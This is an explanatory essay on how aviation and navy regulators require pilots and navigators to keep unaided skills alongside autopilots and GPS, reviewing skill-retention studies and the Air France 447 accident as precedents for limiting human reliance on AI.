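# Required unaided skills in aviation and navigation as precedents for limits on reliance on AI

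## Autopilots, satellite navigation and the skills they replace

Airliners fly mostly on automatic systems, and ships find their position mostly by satellite. Regulators and navies have therefore had to decide how much unaided skill pilots and navigators must keep, meaning the ability to do a task without the automated system that normally does or guides it. This decision matters when automation fails, as it did in 2009, when the crew of Air France flight 447 lost control after ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The requirements can also change over time. The US Naval Academy, for example, stopped teaching navigation by sextant and later resumed it.

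People who hand programming, writing or medical diagnosis to artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar decision, with much less experience to guide them. The older cases are therefore worth examining to find out what limits on reliance authorities have set, whether those limits worked, and whether they would suit AI.

### What the cockpit systems do

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to follow a target the pilot has chosen. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the example of a turn to a heading of 270 degrees. The pilot selects the heading with a knob. The system reads the present heading and bank angle, calculates which way and how far to turn, and sets a suitable bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less. Electric actuators called servos then move the control surfaces. The pilot still has to check that the right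 mode has engaged and watch that the aircraft turns as intended.

An autothrottle adjusts engine thrust to hold a speed, while the autopilot operates the flight controls. Some smaller airliners have no autothrottle, so their pilots set the power by hand even when the autopilot is flying.

A flight director computes the control inputs a pilot should make and displays them as bars or a V-shaped symbol on the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude. The pilot keeps the aircraft symbol lined up with them. The same computation can drive the autopilot. A pilot who follows the bars by hand is therefore practising the movements, while the computer calculates how steeply to bank and when to level off.

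The flight management computer behind these systems tracks the aircraft's position and stores the route as a series of points called waypoints. When the aircraft reaches one waypoint, the computer makes the next one active and the autopilot steers for it. All this equipment follows its settings whether or not they make sense. The FAA warns that an autopilot in heading mode disregards the stored route and holds the selected heading until the fuel runs out.

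The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016) describes four levels at which airline pilots use automation.

| Level | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-flight | On | On | Programs the flight beforehand and monitors it |
| Tactical auto-flight | On | On | Enters changes of heading, speed and altitude on a control panel |
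| Manual | Off | On | Flies by hand with guidance from the flight director |
| Full manual | Off | Off | Flies by hand without the flight director |

Pilots use the third level mainly for takeoff, the first part of the departure and landing. The Inspector General's examples of when pilots use full manual are avoiding another aircraft and recovering from an undesired state such as a stall, in which the wings lose lift. So pilots tend to use the most demanding level when something has already gone wrong.

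The ladder is useful for explanation but less suitable as a basis for rules. *Flightpath Management* (2022), an FAA advisory circular for airlines, points out that pilots switch the systems on and off independently, in combinations that do not form a clear order. A crew may have the autopilot on and the autothrottle off, a combination that is not in the table. The FAA advises airlines not to define levels rigidly, except for everything on and everything off.

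The definition of manual flight is correspondingly broad, covering any control of pitch, bank, yaw or thrust by hand, with or without guidance from a flight director. An hour of manual flight could mean moving the thrust levers while the autopilot steers, or it could mean flying on raw data, meaning basic instrument readings without a flight director, moving map or flight management computer. Even full manual flight in the Inspector General's sense doesn't require flying on raw data, since a pilot can switch off the flight director and keep the map. A rule that requires a certain amount of manual flight therefore has to specify which kind.

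The usual figure for how much airline pilots fly by hand is uncertain. Senior FAA officials told the Office of Inspector General that pilots use automated systems 90 percent of the time, but they had no industry-wide analysis to confirm this. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot.

Pilots only partly control how much they fly by hand and how much they leave to the autopilot. US regulations prohibit using the autopilot during takeoff and the initial climb below 500 feet, unless the FAA has approved a lower height for that aircraft. Above 29,000 feet, controllers may separate aircraft by 1,000 feet vertically instead of the earlier 2,000, and airlines require their crews to use the autopilot to hold altitude that closely. Pilots therefore often can't hand-fly a whole trip for practice.

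### Finding a position

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of US satellites that broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver works out its distance from each satellite from how long the signal took to arrive. Three distances are enough to fix a point, but the receiver's clock is not accurate enough to measure them well. An error of one millionth of a second shifts each distance by about 300 metres. A fourth satellite lets the receiver solve for the clock error, and the user sees only the resulting position.

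Before GPS, aircraft over land mostly followed radio beacons. The standard type, the VOR (very high frequency omnidirectional range), gives an aircraft its bearing from a ground station, and companion equipment gives the distance. The pilot tunes a station, confirms its identity and follows a chosen line towards or away from it, then repeats the process with the next station. An autopilot can hold the line, but the FAA notes that on many aircraft the pilot must still tune and identify each station by hand. A flight management computer with satellite navigation removes the need to do this or to fly from beacon to beacon. By 2016 the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 procedures that use such systems, and the Office of Inspector General expected pilots to have even fewer chances to practise manual flight as the number grew.

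Dead reckoning needs no outside signal. The navigator starts from a known position and applies heading, speed and elapsed time, with an allowance for wind or current. A ship that steams east at 12 knots for ten hours should be 120 nautical miles east of its starting point. If an unnoticed current of half a knot has been pushing it south, it is also five miles south of the plotted position, and the error grows until the navigator determines the ship's position by another method. Inertial navigation systems automate the same idea with sensors that measure acceleration and rotation, and their errors also grow with time.

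Out of sight of land, that fix traditionally came from celestial navigation. The navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle of the sun, the moon, a planet or a star above the horizon, and notes the exact time. For a star, an almanac gives the spot on the Earth directly beneath it at that moment. Each sixtieth of a degree lower in the sky puts the ship one nautical mile farther from that spot, so a single sight places the ship somewhere on a large circle around it. A second star gives a second circle, and the two cross at two points, usually so far apart that dead reckoning shows which is right.

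Celestial navigation is slow, fails under cloud and needs an accurate clock, since an error of four seconds can move the result by a mile. But it needs no radio signal, whereas GPS signals are so weak at the ground that a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. A dead-reckoning plot also gives a navigator an expected position to compare with the receiver's, which someone who only reads the screen lacks.

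### Which documents bind

Authorities have written a great deal about keeping these skills, but much of it is not binding. In the United States, the FAA certifies aircraft and pilots and runs air traffic control. Its regulations have the force of law, and those for airlines are mostly in Part 121. The FAA states that its guidance documents do not have the force of law unless a statute, regulation or contract gives them that force.

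The FAA uses advisory circulars to describe an acceptable way to comply with a regulation, though an airline may propose another. It uses safety alerts to warn airlines about a hazard, and may recommend a response. *Safety Alerts for Operators* (2006), the FAA order that set up the alerts, makes any recommended action voluntary and leaves the responsibility for taking it with the operator.

In January 2013, the FAA issued a non-binding safety alert encouraging airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually. That November, it published a training rule under which pilots must, among other things, fly departures and arrivals by hand in the simulator. Airlines did not have to comply with the rule until 2019.

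The FAA's 2022 circular is advisory, but it lists manoeuvres that airline pilots must fly by hand in training. Those requirements come from Part 121, which the FAA cites beside each entry, and they would still apply if the agency withdrew the circular.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts safety rules and inspects how member states apply them, while national authorities license pilots. The European Commission adopts the rules, which apply directly in every member state. Below the rules are "acceptable means of compliance", which EASA's *FAQ n.19117* explains are not binding. An airline that follows these published means is presumed to comply with the rule. An airline that uses its own method must produce evidence that the method meets the rule's intent, whereas a US safety alert requires no such evidence.

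The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 member states, affects pilots indirectly, through national law. Its *International Standards and Recommended Practices* distinguishes standards, which ICAO regards as "necessary" for safe or regular air navigation, from recommended practices, which it regards as "desirable". States undertake to conform to standards and to notify ICAO where their own practice differs, but only to try to conform to recommended practices.

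The comparable body for merchant shipping is the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for keeping shipping safe and secure and preventing pollution from ships. Its treaties bind the governments that accept them, and those governments enforce them on their own ships. IMO has no enforcement powers, according to its *Conventions*. It does have authority to vet how countries that have joined its treaty on seafarers' standards train, examine and certify their crews. Navies set their own training requirements, so a naval decision about the sextant and an IMO rule about merchant officers are separate precedents, even when they concern the same skill.

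### Four forms of reliance threshold

A reliance threshold is a stated level of dependence, or of remaining unaided ability, at which some action is required. "Pilots should stay sharp" is not a threshold because it specifies neither a level nor a required action. Thresholds can take at least four forms.

- **A recent-experience limit** suspends a privilege unless a person has performed certain tasks within a set period. A US airline pilot may not serve as a required member of the flight crew without having made three takeoffs and three landings in that type of aircraft, or an approved simulator, in the previous 90 days.
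- **A proficiency standard** is a level of performance that a person must show in a test. US airline pilots must fly an instrument approach by hand, to a set accuracy, while the examiner simulates an engine failure.
- **A practice quota** is a required amount or share of work done without the automated system. An airline might tell its pilots to fly by hand for at least ten hours a month. The FAA uses that very example for a policy that airlines should avoid unless validated scientific evidence supports it.
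- **A required fallback** obliges an operator to keep people, equipment or procedures ready to take over when the main system is lost. Under the IMO's main safety treaty, a ship must carry a magnetic compass, or some other means of finding its heading, that works without a power supply.

Each form of requirement measures something different, and a person or a ship can satisfy it while the skill decays. Three landings meet the 90-day limit whether the weather is calm or rough. The FAA cautions that many of the exercises pilots must hand-fly in tests are well known and repetitive, and may not measure their skill at anything else. A pilot could spend all ten hours a month following the flight director's bars. A ship's compass is of little use to an officer who has never steered by one.

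## Which unaided skills fade without practice

Flying an airliner without automation takes hand-eye and cognitive skills. The hand-eye skills are scanning the instruments and moving the controls in response. The cognitive skills include keeping track of the aircraft's position, knowing which step comes next and working out which instrument has failed. Cognitive skills seem to fade faster. It is less clear how well hand-eye skills last, because researchers have set pilots very different tasks and marked them to different standards.

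### Forgetting after a break from flying

In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer taught two groups of people to fly an aircraft simulator on instruments and retested them after four months without practice. Both groups had forgotten a significant part of the procedures, the sequences of separate actions that a flight requires. Their control of the simulated aircraft declined much less. It worsened on some measures, but never by enough to matter in a real flight.

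In one experiment, one group received twice as much training as the other. Gardlin and Sitterley (1972) reviewed this and similar experiments for NASA in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, which examined what astronauts might forget on long missions. They concluded that extra training did not reduce how much skill people lost. It did raise the level they started from, so they still performed better at the retest.

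The same review found that people relearned steering tasks much faster than procedures. In some cases, they needed only five minutes of retraining to regain as much as 75 percent of what they had lost. A pilot whose manual flying is rusty may therefore recover the skill during a flight, although many emergencies allow less than five minutes.

Gardlin and Sitterley doubted that steering and procedures are fundamentally different. They argued that steering tasks usually have more order in space and time, which makes them easier to remember than an arbitrary series of switches. If so, people could remember a well-organised procedure but forget how to do a complicated steering task. The experiments that varied how orderly a task was gave mixed results, but the argument is a reason not to assume that all manual skills last without practice.

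The results for new pilots in real aircraft were worse. *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification* (Childs, Spears and Prophet, 1983) reports on newly licensed private pilots who repeatedly took the same flight test. Their performance declined on every task, and nearly all the declines were statistically significant. Pilots who took no further training did almost all their forgetting in the first eight months. At the two-year test, every pilot failed to acknowledge at least one instruction from air traffic control, and 70 percent began at least one stall exercise with the wrong procedure.

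By the end, these pilots had an average of only 162 flying hours and had last flown, on average, more than five months earlier. Half of the original 42 had dropped out. The study is therefore a poor guide to how much an airline captain would forget, but it has the advantage of measuring the same people repeatedly. It also found the largest losses on tasks that combine thinking with control of the aircraft, a pattern we would miss if we simply divided skills into hand-eye and cognitive.

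### Experienced pilots without their usual systems

Airline pilots fly regularly but spend much of the time supervising automation. They might keep their cognitive skills in use by closely following what the systems are doing. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this in a NASA simulator with 16 volunteer Boeing 747-400 pilots. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours each, including 623 in the previous year. All 16 said their initial training had included considerable practice without an autopilot or flight director.

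To test hand-eye skills, the researchers had the pilots fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew gives up on landing and climbs away along a published route. The pilots used three combinations of equipment:

- **Autopilot**, with the flight director and autothrottle also on. They flew only the arrival this way.
- **By hand with the flight director**, leaving the autothrottle on.
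- **By hand without the flight director**, apparently moving the thrust levers themselves as well.

The researchers called the last combination "raw data", but the pilots were still following a route stored in the flight management computer. An error meant straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or so far off course that the deviation needle reached the end of its scale. The table gives the number of assignments on which pilots made an error.

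| Phase and error | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without flight director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival, speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival, altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach, alignment with runway | Not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach, descent path | Not flown | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach, speed | Not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
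| Missed approach, course | Not flown | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach, speed | Not flown | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach, altitude | Not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Pilots flying by hand rarely strayed off course, even without the flight director. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills were mostly intact, though somewhat rusty. The exception was speed during the missed approach, where pilots made errors on 38 percent of assignments when the flight director was off.

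The paper's text attributes those extra speed errors to the pilots who had the flight director, but its table shows the opposite. In the table, the odds of an error were 12 to 20 without the flight director and 2 to 30 with it. The text reports the same ninefold difference in odds, so only the labels conflict. The table is more likely to be right, because pilots without the flight director also did slightly worse on the other two measures of the missed approach, and the paper recommends more practice without it. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, a summary for the Flight Safety Foundation, reprinted both the table and the sentence that contradicts it.

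The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the flight director. If the pilots who flew without it also set the thrust by hand, their speed errors may have come from flying without the autothrottle.

#### Navigating by radio beacon

The researchers then took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by VOR, the older system of radio beacons. None of the 16 said they ever practised this. In this test, errors also included missing a required point by more than three nautical miles or an assigned heading by more than 10 degrees.

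Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 flew to it without difficulty. So they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. The trouble came in keeping up with the flight:

- Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude that they had read on the chart and said aloud.
- Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart.
- Seven missed the missed approach point, where a pilot who can't see the runway must give up on landing.
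- Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.
- Six flew the wrong heading on the missed approach.

Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors. Some of the errors had a common cause. The four pilots who had set the wrong course passed east of the missed approach point, and they were four of the seven counted as missing it. The paper reports that they were two miles or more off, but its own limit was three miles, so the count of seven may be slightly too high.

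#### Diagnosing a failed instrument

The pilots also faced three instrument failures, and the system that would normally announce them had been secretly disabled. In the first two, the altimeter or heading indicator on the pilot's own side gave false readings while others in the cockpit still worked. Almost all the pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 69 percent checked another altimeter and 63 percent another heading indicator. Three quarters of the pilots disregarded the flight director and followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

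In the third failure, the researchers blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, which made every airspeed reading in the cockpit false. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column, warned that the aircraft was close to a stall. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the others had between four and 13.

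Seven pilots said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings at least sometimes in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. A regulator that requires practice with failures may therefore achieve little unless the failures vary.

It is less certain that the pilots had once been better at this, because the researchers tested them only once and had no comparison group of pilots used to older cockpits. Such pilots might also have come close to stalling with every airspeed reading false and the warnings disabled.

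#### Paying attention to the automation

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. The share of unrelated thoughts was 20 percent on autopilot, 12 percent when flying by hand with the flight director and 7 percent when flying by hand without it.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often when the airspeed readings were false (correlation 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight when the automation is on lose the skills they would need without it.

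If that is right, pilots could preserve their cognitive skills by supervising more actively, without switching off any automation. But the evidence is weak. The correlation of 0.56 comes from only 16 pilots, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. It could also arise because less able pilots are more prone to distraction. And telling pilots to pay more attention may not work, since the researchers cite growing evidence that people find it hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

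### Why the findings on hand flying differ

Other researchers have found more serious weaknesses in hand flying. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, tested 30 US airline pilots during their regular training. They flew a takeoff, a landing approach, a holding pattern, a missed approach and a takeoff with an engine failure. They had no briefing, autothrottle, flight director, flight management computer or map. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 meant the standard required for an airline transport pilot certificate. The average grade was below 4 on all five, ranging from less than 2.4 for the holding pattern to 3.2 for takeoffs.

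In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009), 66 Boeing 737 pilots flew an approach and a missed approach in a simulator with one engine shut down and a crosswind. An examiner judged that 78 percent met the standard the airline wanted. The other 22 percent were tolerable but noticeably weaker, although none of the 66 had failed the licence check they took just before the experiment.

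The simulator also recorded how precisely the pilots flew. Those who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held a steadier airspeed. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.44, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation between pilots. Total flying hours made no detectable difference. Ebbatson compared practice with dozens of measures, so some correlations would appear by chance, but the one for airspeed is probably too strong to be one of them. Recent practice was not related to how accurately the pilots followed the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway.

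Long-haul pilots make few landings, so comparing them with short-haul pilots gives a sharper contrast in recent practice. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains, who had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had made 16.6. The airline assigned pilots to the test instead of asking for volunteers, because confident pilots may be more likely to volunteer. After a staged failure of the autopilot and flight director, seven captains (26 percent) and two first officers (7 percent) strayed outside the licensing limits on the approach. Those percentages rest on only nine pilots, but the captains' average deviations were also clearly larger.

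The captains also differed in rank. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) addressed this in *Flying the Needles* with a larger sample of 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet predicted performance better than any other factor, with long-haul pilots doing worse. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school.

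| Study | Pilots | Task by hand | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | 16 | Arrival, approach and missed approach along a stored route | 10 knots, 300 feet or full deflection of the course needle |
| Gillen | 30 | Five manoeuvres without a map, one with an engine failure | Grade of 4 out of 5 |
| Ebbatson | 66 | Approach and missed approach on one engine | Examiner's rating and recorded precision |
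| Haslbeck and colleagues | 57 | Approach after losing the autopilot and flight director | One dot of deviation from the landing beams |

Part of the disagreement comes from different standards for what counts as an error. In the 747 experiment, the researchers counted an error only when a pilot drifted far enough for the needle to reach the end of its scale. The one-dot limit that Haslbeck and colleagues used is usually half as wide. In Gillen's grading, a pilot who strayed slightly and promptly corrected it received a 3, which is below the certificate standard. The average of 3.2 for takeoffs is therefore consistent with small, quickly corrected errors. An average below 2.4 is more worrying because it means at least some pilots made major errors.

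The tasks also differed. Gillen removed the map, so his pilots had to keep track of their position as well as steer. They did worst in the holding pattern, an oval flown around a fixed point, which depends heavily on knowing where the aircraft is and what comes next. Their low grades may therefore partly reflect the cognitive weakness that Casner and colleagues found when they removed the flight management computer.

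The 747 experiment compared the same pilots with and without their equipment, whereas the studies by Ebbatson and by Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots who had practised recently with others who had not. These findings are compatible, since most pilots may still fly acceptably by hand while those who practise fly better.

However, Gillen found no difference between pilots of large widebody aircraft, who make few landings, and pilots of smaller aircraft, who make many. He suggests that the widebody pilots' longer experience of older, less automated aircraft made up for their lack of recent practice. He could also have missed a real difference, because the groups had only 12 and 18 pilots.

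Airspeed was a weak point for both the 747 pilots on the missed approach and Ebbatson's less practised 737 pilots. Holding a speed takes hand-eye skill, but it also requires a pilot to anticipate how the aircraft will respond to changes in thrust and pitch. Expert pilots told Ebbatson in interviews that they relied on refined mental models to make these predictions. Speed control therefore doesn't fit neatly into either category, and it is a better candidate for regular practice than steering alone.

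Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that in real flights at one large airline, 30 percent of pilots used the rudder excessively and repeatedly after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. But this doesn't show that a skill has faded, since those pilots may always have flown that way.

### Whether following the flight director counts as unaided

A pilot who steers by hand while following the flight director moves the controls unaided but has help deciding how far to pitch or bank. Whether a skill is unaided therefore depends on the task.

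Pilots mostly practise flying by hand with the flight director on. In the 747 study, 11 of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes turned off the autopilot but kept the flight director on to maintain their skills. Only two said they practised with everything off. Casner and colleagues concluded that following the flight director by hand is probably not enough to maintain the skill of scanning instruments. Four fifths of Gillen's pilots strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but their answers did not show whether they used the flight director when they did.

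A pilot who turns off the flight director but keeps the map and the stored route could fly every approach by hand and never practise keeping track of position. A pilot could also practise navigating by beacon while the autopilot holds the course. Hours of hand flying are therefore a poor measure of the skills that faded most in the 747 study. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could maintain those skills on computer-based simulators, without the risk of practising with passengers on board.

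### Pilots' judgment of their own skill

Most pilots in two studies reported that their flying skills had declined. In Ebbatson's study, 77 percent said that operating a highly automated aircraft had made their hand flying worse. In Gillen's, 79 percent agreed at least somewhat that their basic instrument skills had declined. Airlines could let pilots choose what to practise if pilots could also tell which skills they were losing.

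Pilots can overestimate how much of their unaided skill remains. All 30 pilots in Gillen's study agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they could fly a takeoff, an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach using only basic instruments. They then scored below the certificate standard on average. Their self-ratings did not correlate with their grades, and Gillen concluded that they had a false sense of confidence. Because nobody disagreed with the statement, the ratings varied too little to separate strong pilots from weak ones, but the pilots as a group clearly expected to do better than they did.

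Childs and colleagues asked private pilots to predict their performance before a test flight and to evaluate it afterwards. At eight months, the pilots could judge their overall proficiency moderately well, but had almost no ability to judge how well they did on specific tasks. Written exam scores did not predict errors in the air either. A pilot who knows that some skills have faded may therefore still practise the wrong ones, and needs someone else to observe a flight and identify which skills have faded.

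Pilots may also notice fading skills more easily in others than in themselves. Ebbatson cites a 1985 survey of pilots who had moved to the Boeing 767 from older aircraft. Over 80 percent strongly agreed that the new technology could degrade hand flying, but only 63 percent thought their own skills had suffered.

### The missing rate of decline

To limit time without practice, a regulator needs to know how quickly skills fade. The studies of airline pilots can't provide this because they are cross-sectional, comparing different people or conditions at one point in time. To measure the rate, researchers would have to test the same pilots repeatedly while some practised and others did not, ideally assigning them to the two groups at random.

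Ebbatson's study did not randomly assign pilots to practice, so those who often flew by hand may have done so partly because they were already better at it. Confident pilots have more reason to switch off the autopilot. Halldale reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear triggering alerts in the systems that monitor their flight data, and weaker pilots are more likely to trigger them.

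Comparing fleets reduces this problem because pilots have less control over how many landings their routes include, but it introduces others. The long-haul captains whom Haslbeck and colleagues tested were on average 20 years older than the first officers and flew a much heavier aircraft. The captains' two most recent simulator sessions had focused on command decisions, while the first officers' had included hand flying. In a later study, Haslbeck and Hoermann separated rank from fleet, but long-haul and short-haul pilots still tend to fly different aircraft.

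Small samples can also miss rare but dangerous failures. If none of 16 pilots makes a particular error, the true rate could still be about one in six. The 747 pilots had also learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if flight schools put less emphasis on these skills. They studied deskilling, the loss of an ability that pilots once had. Pilots who train with automation from the start could instead fail to acquire the ability at all, which is called never-skilling.

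Although no rate of skill loss has been measured, Leonidov (2025) uses one in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, which proposes a training programme based on the formula *R*(*t*) = *R*(0)e<sup>−*λt*</sup>, where *R*(*t*) is the skill left after a time *t* without practice and *λ* is the rate of forgetting. He sets the minimum acceptable level at 80 percent of the original skill. He bases the rate on a finding he attributes to Casner and colleagues, that cognitive skills decline by about 30 percent over four months without practice. At that rate, a pilot would fall below the minimum after about two and a half months.

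Casner and colleagues tested working pilots once, with no four-month break, so they did not measure how much skills decline over four months. In their paper, four months is the interval in the 1971 study, and roughly 30 percent is the share of the variation in navigation errors associated with wandering thoughts. Their experiment provides no basis for a practice interval calculated from those two numbers.

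## Automation dependence in the accident reports

Automation dependence means being unable to perform safely when an automated system fails, is misconfigured or is withdrawn. Investigators have found signs of it in several airline accidents, and some have recommended more practice in flying by hand. But the term covers several kinds of failure, and more hand flying would remedy only some of them.

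### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how automation can weaken the skills people need when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the cockpit. She argued that a designer who considers people unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks that are too difficult to automate. People must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails, but the machine does the routine work that would have kept them in practice for those rare, hard cases.

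An operator who takes over from automation needs manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to find the fault. Bainbridge thought manual skills deteriorate with disuse, especially the sense of how much to move a control and when. An operator who has lost that sense may overcorrect repeatedly and make the process swing around its target. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from these corrections. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

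Automation weakens cognitive skills because people retrieve knowledge less easily if they rarely use it, and they may never properly learn what they have only heard in a classroom. Operators also need time to build up a picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Someone who must take over from a machine within seconds does not have that time.

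Monitoring doesn't solve the problem, because even motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on a simulator if that was impractical. She wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

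Her paper makes an argument about how skills are lost but doesn't measure how fast. The later experiments with airline pilots support her argument more strongly for cognitive skills than for manual ones. She also expected the problem to grow as the operators of her time, who had learned their skills before automation arrived, were replaced by people who had not.

### Four failures under one name

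Accident reports can describe at least four different failures as dependence on automation:

- **A lost skill.** The pilot could once do the task but no longer can. Practice should help.
- **A skill never taught.** The pilot never learned the task. Routine flying won't help if the task never comes up on a routine flight.
- **A misunderstood mode.** The pilot can fly the aircraft but is wrong about what the automation is doing. The remedy is better training on the system or a simpler design.
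- **Poor monitoring.** The pilot has the skill and understands the system, but doesn't notice that something is going wrong.

Investigators can show that a pilot lost a skill only if they have evidence that the pilot once had it. Training records usually show only that a pilot passed, often in an exercise unlike the accident. Investigators can establish the other three failures more easily from training syllabuses, flight data and cockpit recordings.

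### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. The French accident investigation authority reconstructed the following sequence in the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012):

1. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The displayed speeds became inconsistent, and the autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected.
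2. The flight computers rejected the airspeed data and switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which removed the aircraft's normal protection against stalling.
3. The pilot flying made large movements to level the wings and also pulled the nose up. It rose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed.
4. The other copilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing.
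5. The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up.
6. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and stalled. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, it was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute.
7. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

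The BEA simulated the first minute and found that without the pilot's inputs the aircraft would have rolled gradually, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little, so the loss of airspeed data did not itself make the aircraft climb. The pilot's roll corrections were so large that they kept the aircraft rocking from side to side, much as Bainbridge had predicted for an operator out of practice.

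The design of the stall warning made recovery harder. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, which silenced it.

#### Lost, or never taught

The BEA's strongest evidence concerns a skill the crew had never been taught. Neither copilot had trained in flight at high altitude to handle the aircraft by hand or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. In a simulator, they had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning. The margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller at cruising altitude.

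All three pilots had also done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the months before the accident. But the exercise lacked the stream of failure messages that appeared on the real flight, none of which identified the airspeed problem. The BEA thought this difference might explain why the crew did not connect what they saw with the procedure they had practised.

Some evidence suggests that manual skill had faded. An internal Air France safety review had found poor handling skills among some long-haul pilots and some pilots whom the airline had trained from scratch. The pilot flying had made one landing in the previous 30 days, compared with an average of 3.4 for the long-haul captains whom Haslbeck and colleagues tested. The other copilot had flown the outbound leg to meet a recent-experience requirement. But the BEA had no earlier measurement of either man's handling at high altitude,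 so it could not show a decline.

Confusion about the automation probably contributed too. The flight director's bars disappeared and reappeared several times without any action by the crew. When they returned just before the continuous stall warning, they showed the pitch needed to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thought the pilot might have followed them, but could not be sure. He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which is normally true when its protections are working.

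#### Comparison with other crews

The BEA examined 13 other cases in which an A330 or the similar A340 lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in every case, but none of the aircraft left its safe range of speeds and angles. In one case the readings were continuously invalid for three minutes and 20 seconds, whereas on Air France 447 no display was wrong for more than about a minute during the initial failure.

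As far as the BEA could tell, the other crews did not follow the procedure either. Four did not identify the problem correctly, and almost all the crews that heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. The other crews survived these mistakes, and most held a normal cruising attitude or descended, whereas Air France 447 made a sustained climb.

In an earlier case, which the BEA left out of the 13 for lack of a crew report, two pilots at the Brazilian airline TAM also made extreme control movements after their probes iced up. The stall warning sounded several times, but they responded by pushing the nose down, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. A crew could therefore recover from a startled first reaction if they responded correctly to the warning.

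#### Whether more hand flying would have helped

More routine hand flying would probably not have been enough. Pilots normally hand-fly at low altitude, where the aircraft has a wider margin from a stall, and they keep the autopilot on in cruise because of the rules on vertical separation. The BEA described manual flying at high altitude as non-existent and found that training did not make up for this.

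Practice without a flight director might have helped the pilot watch the aircraft's pitch instead of the director's bars, but this is speculative. Simulator practice with an unexpected failure at high altitude would have addressed the accident more directly.

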